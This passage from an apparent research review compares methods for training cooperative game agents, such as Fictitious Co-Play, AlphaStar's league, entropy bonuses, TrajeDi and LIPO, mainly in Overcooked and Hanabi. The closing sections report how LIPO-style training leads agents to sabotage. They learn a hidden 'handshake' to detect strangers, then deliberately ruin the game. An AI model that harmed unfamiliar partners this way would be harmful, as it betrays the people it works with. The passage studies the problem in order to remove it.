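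*PECAN* (2023) controls partners' skill directly. It groups existing policies by skill level, then combines policies into an ensemble to form each practice partner. These ensembles were more varied than ones made without the grouping, and their skill followed the level of their component policies. The method can therefore produce partners at a chosen level, but comparing ensembles with and without grouping is different from removing one level at a time.

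To separate the effects of the two snapshots, one would train a cooperator with the 32 finished partners plus 32 untrained ones, and another with the 32 finished partners plus their half-trained versions. Both pools would have 64 members. They would share the same 32 self-play runs, so the experiment would add little computation beyond training the two cooperators.

### Other comparisons of partner variety

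Before Fictitious Co-Play, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul compared several ways to obtain varied partners in fully cooperative games (*Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They judged the methods by cross-play and by how well agents performed in newly formed teams. Two popular approaches, partner sampling and population-based training, did not reliably produce varied partners. Generating the partners in advance was simple and worked well.

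That conclusion supports making the partners first and freezing them. It is harder to reconcile with the human results of Strouse and colleagues, where a pool of 32 finished partners made in advance appears to have done worse than population play. The two studies used different tasks and test partners, so both results may be right. Making partners in advance may help mostly when they differ in ways the cooperator will later encounter.

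McKee and colleagues measured variety and performance separately. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents that all learned together, and recorded how differently the members would act in the same situation. For two agents $i$ and $j$, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\pi_i(a\mid s)-\pi_j(a\mid s)\big|\right]$$

averaged over all pairs in the population. It is 0 if every agent would act alike and 1 if no two agents would ever choose the same action. McKee and colleagues call it expected action variation. They then tested agents from each population by pairing them with agents from the others.

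| Population size | Action variation in Overcooked | Overcooked reward | Action variation in HarvestPatch | HarvestPatch reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 199.5 | 0.00 | 191.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 263.6 | 0.20 | 190.5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 281.1 | 0.36 | 186.7 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 302.9 | 0.49 | 184.2 |

In Overcooked, agents trained in a population of eight earned about half again as much reward as agents trained through self-play. Most of the gain came from adding a second agent, and the differences among populations of two, four and eight were not statistically significant. Agents from larger populations also won more often in Capture the Flag, a team contest. In HarvestPatch, where six players gather apples that stop growing back if everyone takes too many, the agents became almost as varied as in Overcooked but performed no better. Population size also had no significant effect in Traffic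 Navigation, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding, though the agents there varied much less (0.18 in a population of eight).

Variety in partners' behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether they will be useful for practice. The Overcooked result also shows that a small population without any snapshots can beat self-play, which fits the fairly good results of population play with people. However, McKee and colleagues tested only with agents, and their populations included no early snapshots for comparison.

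*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, by Knott, Carroll and colleagues, reports the result that fits least well with the expectation that more variety produces a better cooperator. The study compared two kinds of artificial human in four new kitchens. The first was a behavioural clone, and clones in the same pool differed only in their random seed. The second was a hand-built planner that listed the jobs to be done, chose one and walked towards it. Settings controlled how often the planner paused, how many jobs ahead it looked, how readily it stepped aside and how often it took a poor route, so a pool of planners could vary in both skill and style.

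Knott and colleagues scored each cooperator on its average reward with 20 unfamiliar partners, half of them clones and half planners, and on a set of hand-written tests. Each test placed the cooperator in a situation with an obvious right response. In one, both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it, so the cooperator should put its own down.

Practising with 20 clones instead of one improved both kinds of score, but practising with 20 planners instead of one usually had no effect or lowered the scores. Knott and colleagues suspected that the planners were so varied that the task became too hard to learn, and suggested that a larger network and longer training might fix this. When they trained cooperators with individual planners from the pool, the results varied widely depending on the planner, which fits their explanation. So does their finding that a pool with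 randomly chosen settings did better overall than one with settings picked for maximum variety. But all the scores rose slowly as they enlarged the hand-picked pool, up to 500 planners, which would be unexpected if the pool were already too varied to learn from.

A pool of ten clones and ten planners gave the highest average reward with unfamiliar partners. This is unsurprising because the test partners were the same mixture. The advantage came entirely from one of the four kitchens. On the hand-written tests, the mixed pool did about as well as the pool of clones. No trained agent scored above 65 percent on those tests, whereas a planner at its most capable settings scored between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the category.

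The planner results suggest that skill variety is not valuable in every form or quantity. They don't directly contradict the ablation, because Knott and colleagues used planners that differed in many ways, not just in skill. Their cooperators may also have been less able to cope with a mixed pool. Knott and colleagues trained them only until the reward stopped improving, while Strouse and colleagues trained each cooperator for a billion steps.

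Knott and colleagues had argued that a cooperator would learn little about people from a pool of random agents unless the pool was extremely large. A third of the Fictitious Co-Play pool consists of untrained agents, and the cooperator did well with people. The useful lessons may have come from the other two thirds, which makes the missing comparison between untrained and half-trained partners more interesting. Knott and colleagues had also tried testing with people, but found that differences in human behaviour would hide any effect unless the sample was huge. Strouse and colleagues got round this by having each person play with every kind of agent, and collected 2,280 games.

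## Past versions as opponents in league training

Practising with past versions comes from competitive games, where an agent that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies without improving. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, both start with rock, and each then plays whatever beats the other's last move. Both play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new move beats the other player's last one, but after three changes neither player is harder to beat.

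### Fictitious play

The mathematician George Brown published a remedy called fictitious play in 1951. Each player responds to the average of everything the other has done so far. If $a_{ij}$ is the payoff for playing move $i$ against move $j$, and $y_j(t)$ is the fraction of the first $t$ rounds in which the opponent played $j$, the player's next move is

$$i_{t+1}\in\arg\max_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

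Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and both players start with rock again. Paper is the best reply to a record of one rock, and also to one rock and one paper, where it averages 0.5 and scissors averages 0. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie. If the players break ties by switching moves, they play scissors for three rounds, then rock for three, then paper again. After ten rounds, each has played rock four times and the other two moves three times each. The players keep cycling through the moves, but each move's share of the record approaches one third, and no opponent can expect to beat that mixture.

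Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley found an example with three moves per player, as Berger (2005) recounts in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.

Robinson's result applies to the whole history of play, so the latest version may still be easy to beat. In the tenth round above, for example, the players play only paper. In fictitious self-play, which applies the idea to neural networks, researchers therefore keep snapshots of the agent and train it against opponents drawn at random from all of them.

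### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players each pick one of three races with different units, then gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a "league" of current agents and frozen past players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

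Twelve agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. They all saved snapshots to the league, and these added up to almost 900 players.

| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a snapshot | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and old main-agent snapshots it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | It carries on learning |
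| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their snapshots if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | It restarts from the imitation stage |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | It restarts with a probability of 25% |

The main agents are meant to play people. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in them, and the league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. If it wins with one surprise attack, its snapshot stays in the league and the main agents have to learn to stop that attack.

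Drawing past players with equal probability wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead choose opponents by how hard they are to beat. If the learning agent beats player $B$ with probability $w_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_{C}f(w_C)},\qquad f(w)=(1-w)^p$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. The table works this out for three opponents and $p=2$. The last column uses another weight, $w(1-w)$, which favours opponents of about the agent's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it, because an agent learns little from games it nearly always loses.

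| Win rate against the opponent | Weight $(1-w)^2$ | Share of games | Share with weight $w(1-w)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 21% |

With the first weight, the agent prepares more for the opponents it does worst against than for the average one, and it plays no games against opponents it always beats. The focus on hard opponents matters because a good counter-strategy may be rare in the league, and an agent that maximised its average win rate could ignore it.

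### What past versions and exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins. A bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in elite bot scores 603. The first comparison left exploiters out of the league and varied the main agents' opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

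| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All past players, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent almost as strong as the mixture, but it was prone to forgetting. Against the earlier version of itself that it did worst against, it won only 46 percent of games on average. Adding past players raised that figure to 71 percent but the rating by only 21 points, so the snapshots mostly prevented forgetting. Training only against past players was much worse than self-play, even with the better matchmaking rule, presumably because the agent played too few games against opponents as good as itself.

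The second comparison added the exploiters. Its last column measures how well a whole league performs against a rival league when each uses its best mixture of players, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative performance of the league |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

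The exploiters added 284 points, far more than the past players did. The test somewhat favours them, because the opponents used for the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run. Even so, agents trained to find weaknesses seem to have added a good deal that the main agents' past versions did not. Vinyals and colleagues also counted the cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70 percent of the time. Among the players of one race, about 3 million cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat older ones.

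AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players on the game's official online ladder, but they owed much of this to human data. In the smaller setting, an agent that made full use of human games reached a rating of 1,540, while one that learned without any reached only 149, well below the built-in bots. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence that past versions can replace recordings of people.

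*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler mixture. OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side game Dota 2, trained against its latest version in 80 percent of games and older versions in the other 20 percent, to keep its strategy from collapsing. It beat the world champions in April 2019, then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, counting those its opponents abandoned.

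### Weak opponents and weak partners

In a competitive game, an agent that can beat strong players will usually beat beginners as well, so the league loses little by dropping weak opponents. AlphaStar's matchmaking rule, if applied to an untrained agent, would have removed it from practice almost at once. Fictitious Co-Play spends a third of its practice games on untrained partners, because a weak partner lowers both players' score and the cooperator has to work around it. The results without snapshots showed that practice with experts alone doesn't teach an agent to do so.

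One could apply the league's rule to cooperation by replacing the win rate with the share of some maximum score. Suppose the cooperator earns 0.1 of the maximum with an untrained partner, 0.5 with a half-trained one and 0.9 with an expert. The rule would then give 76 percent of practice to the untrained partner. That practice might be useful in a kitchen where one cook can do everything, but it would be largely wasted in Forced Coordination, where the cooperator can't make a soup alone. A low win rate usually points to a weakness the agent can correct, whereas a low shared score may only mean that the partner can't do any better. Even so, *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses a form of prioritised sampling in Overcooked.

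Forgetting is still a danger in cooperative training, because an agent that met its partners one after another could lose the habits it had learned with the first ones. Fictitious Co-Play avoids this by drawing partners from the whole pool throughout training. Cycling between strategies is much less of a danger. If two players share a reward and take turns improving, every change raises the reward for both, so they can never return to an earlier, worse pair of strategies. Berger used this kind of argument to prove that fictitious play with alternating turns settles on a single pair of moves in a broad class of games, which includes the button game.

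Under a shared reward, the players settle on one choice too easily. Saving snapshots from one run can't fix this, because once the pair has settled on left, all its later snapshots press left, so the pool still needs separate runs.

### Why agents that train together grow alike

It is hard to get several conventions from a population of agents that all learn together. In the button game, suppose 18 of 32 agents press left, 14 press right, and each plays with random members of the population. A right-presser has 31 possible partners, of whom 13 press right, so it scores 0.42 on average. If it switched to left, it would match the 18 left-pressers and score 0.58. Every switch makes left more common and gives the remaining right-pressers a stronger reason to switch too.

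The same holds if the agents mix the two buttons. When an agent presses left with probability $q$ and the others press left with average probability $m$, its expected score is

$$qm+(1-q)(1-m)$$

This increases with $q$ at the rate $2m-1$. Once $m$ is above one half for everyone's partners, every agent gains by playing left more often, whatever it does now. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, agents gain by differing from the majority. If most of the population plays rock, the best move is paper.

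Strouse and colleagues expected this drift in population play and cited *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which studied the effect of training against different opponents. When every agent trains against every other, all of them have the same objective, and in a variant of rock-paper-scissors they tended to converge on the same strategy. Populations were more varied when each agent trained against a chosen few of the others.

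This is weaker support than it may seem, because Garnelo and colleagues studied only competitive games and found the opposite in the most complex one. In StarCraft II, a population of four agents that all trained against each other was the most varied of the five arrangements they report. It scored 39 percent on a measure of variety based on which units the agents built, while self-play scored 0. It also had the highest win rate against a set of test agents, at 47 percent, though self-play reached 44 percent.

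The incentive to match is a better reason to expect uniformity in cooperative games, but its strength depends on the game. In the button game, each agent has to commit before it sees what its partner does, whereas in Overcooked it can watch the partner and adjust. A population in Overcooked could therefore keep more than one convention if its members learned to recognise which one was in use. Joint training doesn't make agents identical. The populations of eight that McKee and colleagues trained in Overcooked still varied considerably in their actions. However, the full Fictitious Co-Play cooperator scored higher with people than jointly trained agents did.

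### League training and human partners

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show that agents trained partly against past versions of themselves can beat people they have never met. They are much less informative about working with people, where a partner's mistakes also hurt the agent. OpenAI Five did involve teamwork, but Berner and colleagues used copies of one network to control all five heroes, so past versions made its opponents more varied but not its teammates.

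Mixed teams of people and AI agents have also done well in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues caution that this success may have come from the agents' individual ability. An agent that wins most of its fights helps its team even if it ignores its human teammates. Overcooked is a better test of coordination, at least in kitchens where ignoring the partner leads to collisions or an empty pot.

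A few researchers have built league-like methods for cooperation and tested them with people. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents COLE, a method motivated by the concern that an agent's average score with a pool can rise while it remains unable to work with some of the members. COLE grows the pool one agent at a time. To add each agent, it measures how well every pair in the pool plays together, then trains the new agent as an approximate best response to a mixture of the pool, weighted towards the members that are hardest to cooperate with. One version sets the weights using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes on average to the groups it could join. The other uses each member's average score.

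Each of 130 participants in a study compared a COLE agent with one other, randomly assigned agent. Participants generally preferred COLE when asked about fluency, mutual understanding and which partner they liked. The score advantages that Li and colleagues emphasise come from games with unfamiliar agents and the human proxy. These results are encouraging for adaptive matchmaking, which Strouse and colleagues had suggested as a way to avoid choosing partners by hand. But the study compared complete methods, so one can't tell how much of the preference came from growing the pool and how much from the weights.

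AlphaStar's exploiters are harder to transfer to cooperative games. An agent rewarded for lowering the shared score will learn to sabotage the game, for example by blocking a doorway. Practising with it would teach the cooperator little about people who are trying to help. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) limit what the exploiter can do. They first train a generative model on games between cooperative agents. The model compresses a game into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list into a partner's policy. They then freeze the model and let an adversary choose only the numbers, which allows it to pick a difficult partner but prevents it from creating a saboteur.

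The adversary also has a different goal from a StarCraft exploiter. It maximises regret, which Chaudhary and colleagues estimate as

$$S(\pi_p,\pi_p)-S(\pi_c,\pi_p)$$

or the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the cooperator. A partner that can't cook with anyone has no regret to offer, so the adversary looks for partners that play well together but badly with the cooperator. The cooperator learns at the same time, and as it improves with one kind of partner, the adversary moves on to another. In live games with people, this method, called GOAT, achieved better cooperation than five earlier methods.

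GOAT's regret estimate has a drawback when partners vary in skill. Two untrained cooks deliver almost nothing together, so the estimate for an untrained partner is zero or negative, however badly the cooperator plays with it. The cooperator that Strouse and colleagues trained without snapshots averaged only one delivery with such partners, 7.6 fewer than the full version, yet its estimated regret would have been about −1. An adversary trained to maximize this estimate would therefore steer practice away from the partners with whom snapshots made the largest difference. GOAT's success with people suggests that a cooperator can do well without deliberately seeking out such weak partners, though the partners its model generates may vary in skill anyway.

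## Maximum entropy populations and other ways to vary strategy

Fictitious Co-Play relies on random seeds for strategic variety. Several other methods reward partners for playing differently from the rest. Zhao, Song and colleagues proposed one of these methods in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

### A bonus for actions the population rarely takes

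Zhao and colleagues began with a measure they call population diversity. For $n$ partners in situation $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{PD}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where $H$ is entropy, as before, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two partners:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_j(a\mid s)}$$

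It is zero if both partners give every action the same probability, and it grows without limit as one partner comes to rely on an action that the other almost never takes. An unbounded reward can keep training from converging, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. The researchers therefore rewarded a simpler quantity, population entropy, which is the entropy of the average policy $\bar{\pi}$:

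$$\mathrm{PE}(s)=H\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \bar{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Population entropy is never greater than population diversity. The two terms of the diversity measure add up to

$$\mathrm{PD}(s)=-\sum_a\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln\pi_j(a\mid s)$$

and an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Replacing the inner average with $\ln\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)$ therefore gives a smaller or equal number, which is the population entropy. If training raises the entropy to some level, the diversity must be at least as high.

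During training, the program picks one partner at random, lets it play with a copy of itself, and replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r-\alpha\ln\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)$$

The bonus is larger for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.01, the bonus is 0.007 for an action with an average probability of one half and 0.046 for one with an average probability of one percent, which is small compared with the 20 points for a soup. Even a population that moved completely at random would collect only about 7 bonus points in a 400-step game. With a weight of 0.04, it would collect about 29, more than the points for one soup.

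### Opposed strategies and noise

The button game shows what this bonus rewards. Suppose a population has two partners, and consider the probability that each presses left.

| Probability of pressing left | Population entropy | Population diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The bonus discourages two partners from sharing a convention, as in the bottom row. However, it is equally large for two partners that flip coins and two with opposite conventions, because the average policy is a coin flip in both cases. Population diversity does distinguish these cases, but Zhao and colleagues gave it up to keep training stable.

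Population entropy is the partners' average individual entropy plus $D$, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for Fictitious Co-Play partners. For the opposed pair, the entropy is 0.69, with 0.33 from individual randomness and 0.37 from differences between the partners (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). For the coin-flippers, all of the entropy comes from individual randomness.

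The task reward discourages noise to some extent. A partner that presses left 90 percent of the time matches a copy of itself in 82 percent of games, while one that picks left or right with equal probability matches in half. But in Overcooked, a random step often barely lowers the task reward, such as while a soup is cooking, and the bonus can then encourage aimless movement.

Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of their populations at eight weights. A cook has six possible actions, so the entropy can be at most $\ln 6$, or about 1.792. They trained the final cooperators with populations at a weight of 0.01, except in Forced Coordination, where they used 0.04.

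| Kitchen | Entropy without the bonus | Entropy at the weight they used | Highest entropy at any weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.194 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 1.122 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.460 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 |

The entropy of 1.791 in Counter Circuit is almost exactly the maximum, so the average policy there was close to uniform in nearly every situation. Some of this entropy must come from randomness in individual partners, because five partners that were each certain of a different action would reach only $\ln 5$, or 1.61. Most of it probably does, since competent partners should nearly all do the same thing when, for example, a cook stands at the pot with the third onion. The researchers recorded the entropy at the point in training when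 the reward was highest, so perhaps this population never learned to cook and its reward peaked near the start. They did not use this population for the cooperator.

At the weights they used, the bonus raised entropy a lot in Forced Coordination and modestly in Counter Circuit. Entropy hardly changed in the other three kitchens. One of these was Coordination Ring, where it would be most useful to have some partners circle clockwise and others counterclockwise, and entropy there was slightly lower than with no bonus. These are single figures, so small differences may be due to chance.

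A video of the partners suggests that the bonus adds both strategic variety and noise. Without it, five pairs followed much the same routine, in which one cook passed onions and then a plate to the other. With it, the routines differed more, but one cook also threw an onion to a random spot, and Zhao and colleagues describe the play as more random. A cook that acts more randomly usually cooks worse, so the bonus may also make the partners vary somewhat in skill.

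### Practising with the hardest partners

Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the cooperator meets each partner, borrowing AlphaStar's idea of concentrating on the hardest ones so that the agent cannot neglect them. Their program ranks the partners from 1, for the one with whom the cooperator scores highest, to $n$, for the one with whom it scores lowest. It then draws partner $i$ with probability

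$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ was 3. The pool had 15 partners, because the researchers took a beginner, a middle and a best snapshot of each of the five agents. With these numbers, the five hardest partners get 79 percent of the practice games, the middle five get 19 percent and the easiest five get less than 2 percent.

The hardest partners are probably the beginners, as they were for the full Fictitious Co-Play cooperator. If the order of difficulty is the same here, about four fifths of practice goes to beginner snapshots, compared with a third in Fictitious Co-Play. Because the rule uses ranks, beginners would keep that share even as the cooperator improved with them, as long as it still scored lower with them than with everyone else. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhao and colleagues do not report how often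 the program drew each kind of snapshot. If it is right, a rule meant to protect the cooperator against unusual strategies may mainly have given it more practice with unskilled partners.

The researchers support the rule with a theoretical guarantee. Always practising with the hardest partner would improve the cooperator's worst score in the pool, $C$. Suppose a person's policy is so close to some partner's that, for every action in every situation, the ratio of the two probabilities is within $\epsilon$ of 1. Then the cooperator's expected score with that person is greater than

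$$C(1-\epsilon)^T$$

in a game of $T$ steps. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=400$, that is about 2 percent of the worst score in the pool. No real person will match a frozen network even that closely, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

### Results with the proxy and with people

Zhao and colleagues compared their maximum entropy cooperator with five others: one trained by self-play, one from a population that learned together, one trained with TrajeDi partners, one from Fictitious Co-Play, and one whose partners maximised population diversity directly. It scored highest with the human proxy in all five kitchens. They drew the Fictitious Co-Play pool from ten agents rather than five because the smaller number gave worse results.

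Every pool of separately frozen partners in this comparison included snapshots. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave beginner, middle and best versions to the TrajeDi, Fictitious Co-Play and population diversity pools as well as their own. The comparison therefore tests whether an entropy bonus improves a pool that already has skill variety. To test whether entropy can replace snapshots, they would have needed a maximum entropy pool of only finished partners.

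In two ablations with the proxy, removing the entropy bonus lowered the score, and so did drawing all partners with equal probability. Without the bonus, the method is nearly the same as Fictitious Co-Play with five seeds and prioritised sampling, so the first ablation is the cleanest evidence that the bonus improves on snapshots alone. It is odd, though, that the bonus mattered in kitchens where it barely changed the entropy. Either population entropy is a poor measure of how the bonus changed the partners, or some of the gain comes from variation between each method's five training runs.

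Using half as many agents substantially reduces computation, since most of it goes into training the partners. But ten seeds is still a small version of Fictitious Co-Play, which did clearly better with 16 or more seeds than with eight in the original tests.

Zhao and colleagues recruited human players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paired each person with only one kind of agent. Averaged over the five kitchens, the maximum entropy cooperator scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi cooperators, and about as high as two people playing together. The chart of these scores doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable the lead over Fictitious Co-Play is. For self-play and population play, the researchers reused results Carroll and colleagues collected in 2019.

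They describe a cooperator that behaved as one would want. In Coordination Ring it carried soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood, and in Asymmetric Advantages it delivered the soup itself when the person was busy. They contrast this with the self-play and population agents, which usually knew only one way of doing the job. They don't describe how the Fictitious Co-Play cooperator behaved in the same situations, so we can't tell from these observations which habits came from the entropy bonus and which from the snapshots.

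### Trajectory diversity

TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, compares whole games instead of single actions. Lupu, Cui, Hu and Foerster introduced it in 2021. As Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe it, the method trains a varied set of partners together with one agent that must be a good response to all of them. The partners earn reward for playing well and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their games. If $p_i$ gives the probability of every possible game that partner $i$ might play with a copy of itself, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions, the divergence is

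$$H(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

This quantity has the same form as $D$, with games in place of actions. It subtracts each partner's own randomness, so two coin-flippers score zero and two partners with opposite conventions score well. This solves the problem with population entropy.

It still doesn't distinguish a real difference in strategy from a trivial one. If two partners never act at random and nothing else in the kitchen is random, any difference between their games gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, the maximum for two partners. The value is the same whether one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise or they cook identically except for one pointless step. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) compares this to saying a walking robot has a new gait because it wiggled a finger.

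Sarkar and colleagues built a small game to show how this goes wrong. Each of two players makes three choices between left and right without seeing the other's choices. The players can score if the first starts with left and the second ends with left. The other four choices don't matter, so there are 16 versions of this convention, all compatible with one another. The only other way to score requires one exact sequence of all six choices. When the researchers trained pairs of agents with a measure based on differences in action probabilities, both agents almost always learned versions of the easy convention. The agents differed by this measure, but a cooperator trained with them would never have encountered the other convention. The researchers expected TrajeDi to miss it too.

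*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) also gives some reason to doubt that the choice between these measures matters much. Its method evolves a population of agents alongside a population of partners, with a bonus for diversity. Switching the bonus from rewarding differences in actions to rewarding differences in whole games left the results about the same, and both versions clearly beat TrajeDi itself.

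### Partners that cannot work together

One can avoid measuring behaviour altogether by looking at the score. If two partners do well together, any difference between their routes is harmless, and a cooperator that can work with one can probably work with the other. If they do badly together, they may have different conventions. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turned this into a training method called LIPO. Each partner $\pi_j$ in the pool $\mathcal{P}$ maximises

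$$S(\pi_j,\pi_j)-\lambda\max_{\pi_k\in\mathcal{P},\,k\neq j}S(\pi_j,\pi_k)$$

or its score with a copy of itself minus a multiple of its score with the most compatible other partner.

In the button game, suppose one partner already presses left and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A second partner scores 0.5 if it also presses left, 0.25 if it flips a coin, and 1 if it presses right. It gains only by adopting a convention that clashes with the existing one, not by adding noise or changing its route. Because some worthwhile variations are compatible, Charakorn and colleagues added a smaller bonus for them. Each partner receives a random input and scores higher if its actions reveal that input.

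LIPO found more of the possible solutions than the methods it was compared with, both in a matrix game and in a game where two players must meet at one of several landmarks. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run with eight partners produced six different preferences, including chopped onion, tomato-carrot salad and tomato-lettuce salad. Two of these appeared twice. Cooperators trained with such a population were more robust.

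Rewarding incompatibility doesn't guarantee that the pool covers every convention that matters. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives a counterexample in which players must meet in one of four corners. A set of partners covering all four corners scores $36-48\alpha$ under LIPO's objective, where $\alpha$ is the weight on incompatibility. A set that covers only two corners, each twice, scores $40-40\alpha$. The second set scores higher for every positive $\alpha$, but a cooperator trained with it never meets a partner who heads for the other two corners.

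### Sabotage

A partner can also score badly with others on purpose. Suppose a pool already contains one good cook, and a new partner trains with $\lambda=0.5$. With some invented but plausible scores, its choices look like this:

| What the new partner does | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the existing cook | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the existing convention | 200 | 200 | 100 |
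| Learns a different convention that partly clashes | 190 | 60 | 160 |
| Copies the existing convention, but first tests whether its partner is a copy of itself and ruins the game if not | 195 | 0 | 195 |

Sabotage earns the most reward, although the new partner has learned no new way to cook. Sarkar and colleagues use the term "handshake" for a test that an agent uses to check whether its partner is a copy of itself. In their example, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. A copy of the cook will pick the plate up. If the plate stays there, the partner must be a stranger, and the cook stops cooperating. The signal takes a few seconds, so it hardly affects the score in self-play.

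Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged that LIPO gives agents a reason to act against anyone who behaves differently, and that such agents might be unsuitable for playing directly with people. They expected a cooperator that practised with these agents to become more accommodating, because it would have to go along with whatever its partner did. That seems reasonable for partners with real conventions, but with a saboteur, the cooperator can earn a good score only by learning the signal, which no human partner will use.

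Cui and colleagues counted sabotage directly in Hanabi. Using a simpler version of LIPO, they trained new agents to do well with themselves and badly with one of four existing agents. A quarter of the training games were with the existing agent and had inverted rewards. The researchers counted a play as sabotage if the information given to the agent showed that the card was unplayable. The new agents did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times a game with the agent they had trained against, and 1.6 times a game with the other three, which they had never played with. Self-play with an ordinary strong agent produced about 0.06 such plays a game.

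So the agents had learned to punish unfamiliar partners in general. One of them averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself and between 0 and 1.1 with each of the four existing agents.

Cui and colleagues also say that pools of snapshots and diversity losses like TrajeDi's suffer from sabotage, but their experiments include neither. The claim is doubtful for snapshots, because self-play gives agents no reward for harming a stranger. They may play badly with an unfamiliar partner, but they have no incentive to test who their partner is and lose on purpose.

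### Removing the reason to sabotage

Sabotage depends on the agent knowing when the reward has been inverted. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, hides this from the agent. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so any history of play is consistent with many different deals. At any step, the training program may reinterpret the whole history as if the existing agent had been playing all along, and invert the reward. Otherwise it treats the same history as ordinary play. The learning agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it can't base its choice on who its partner is.

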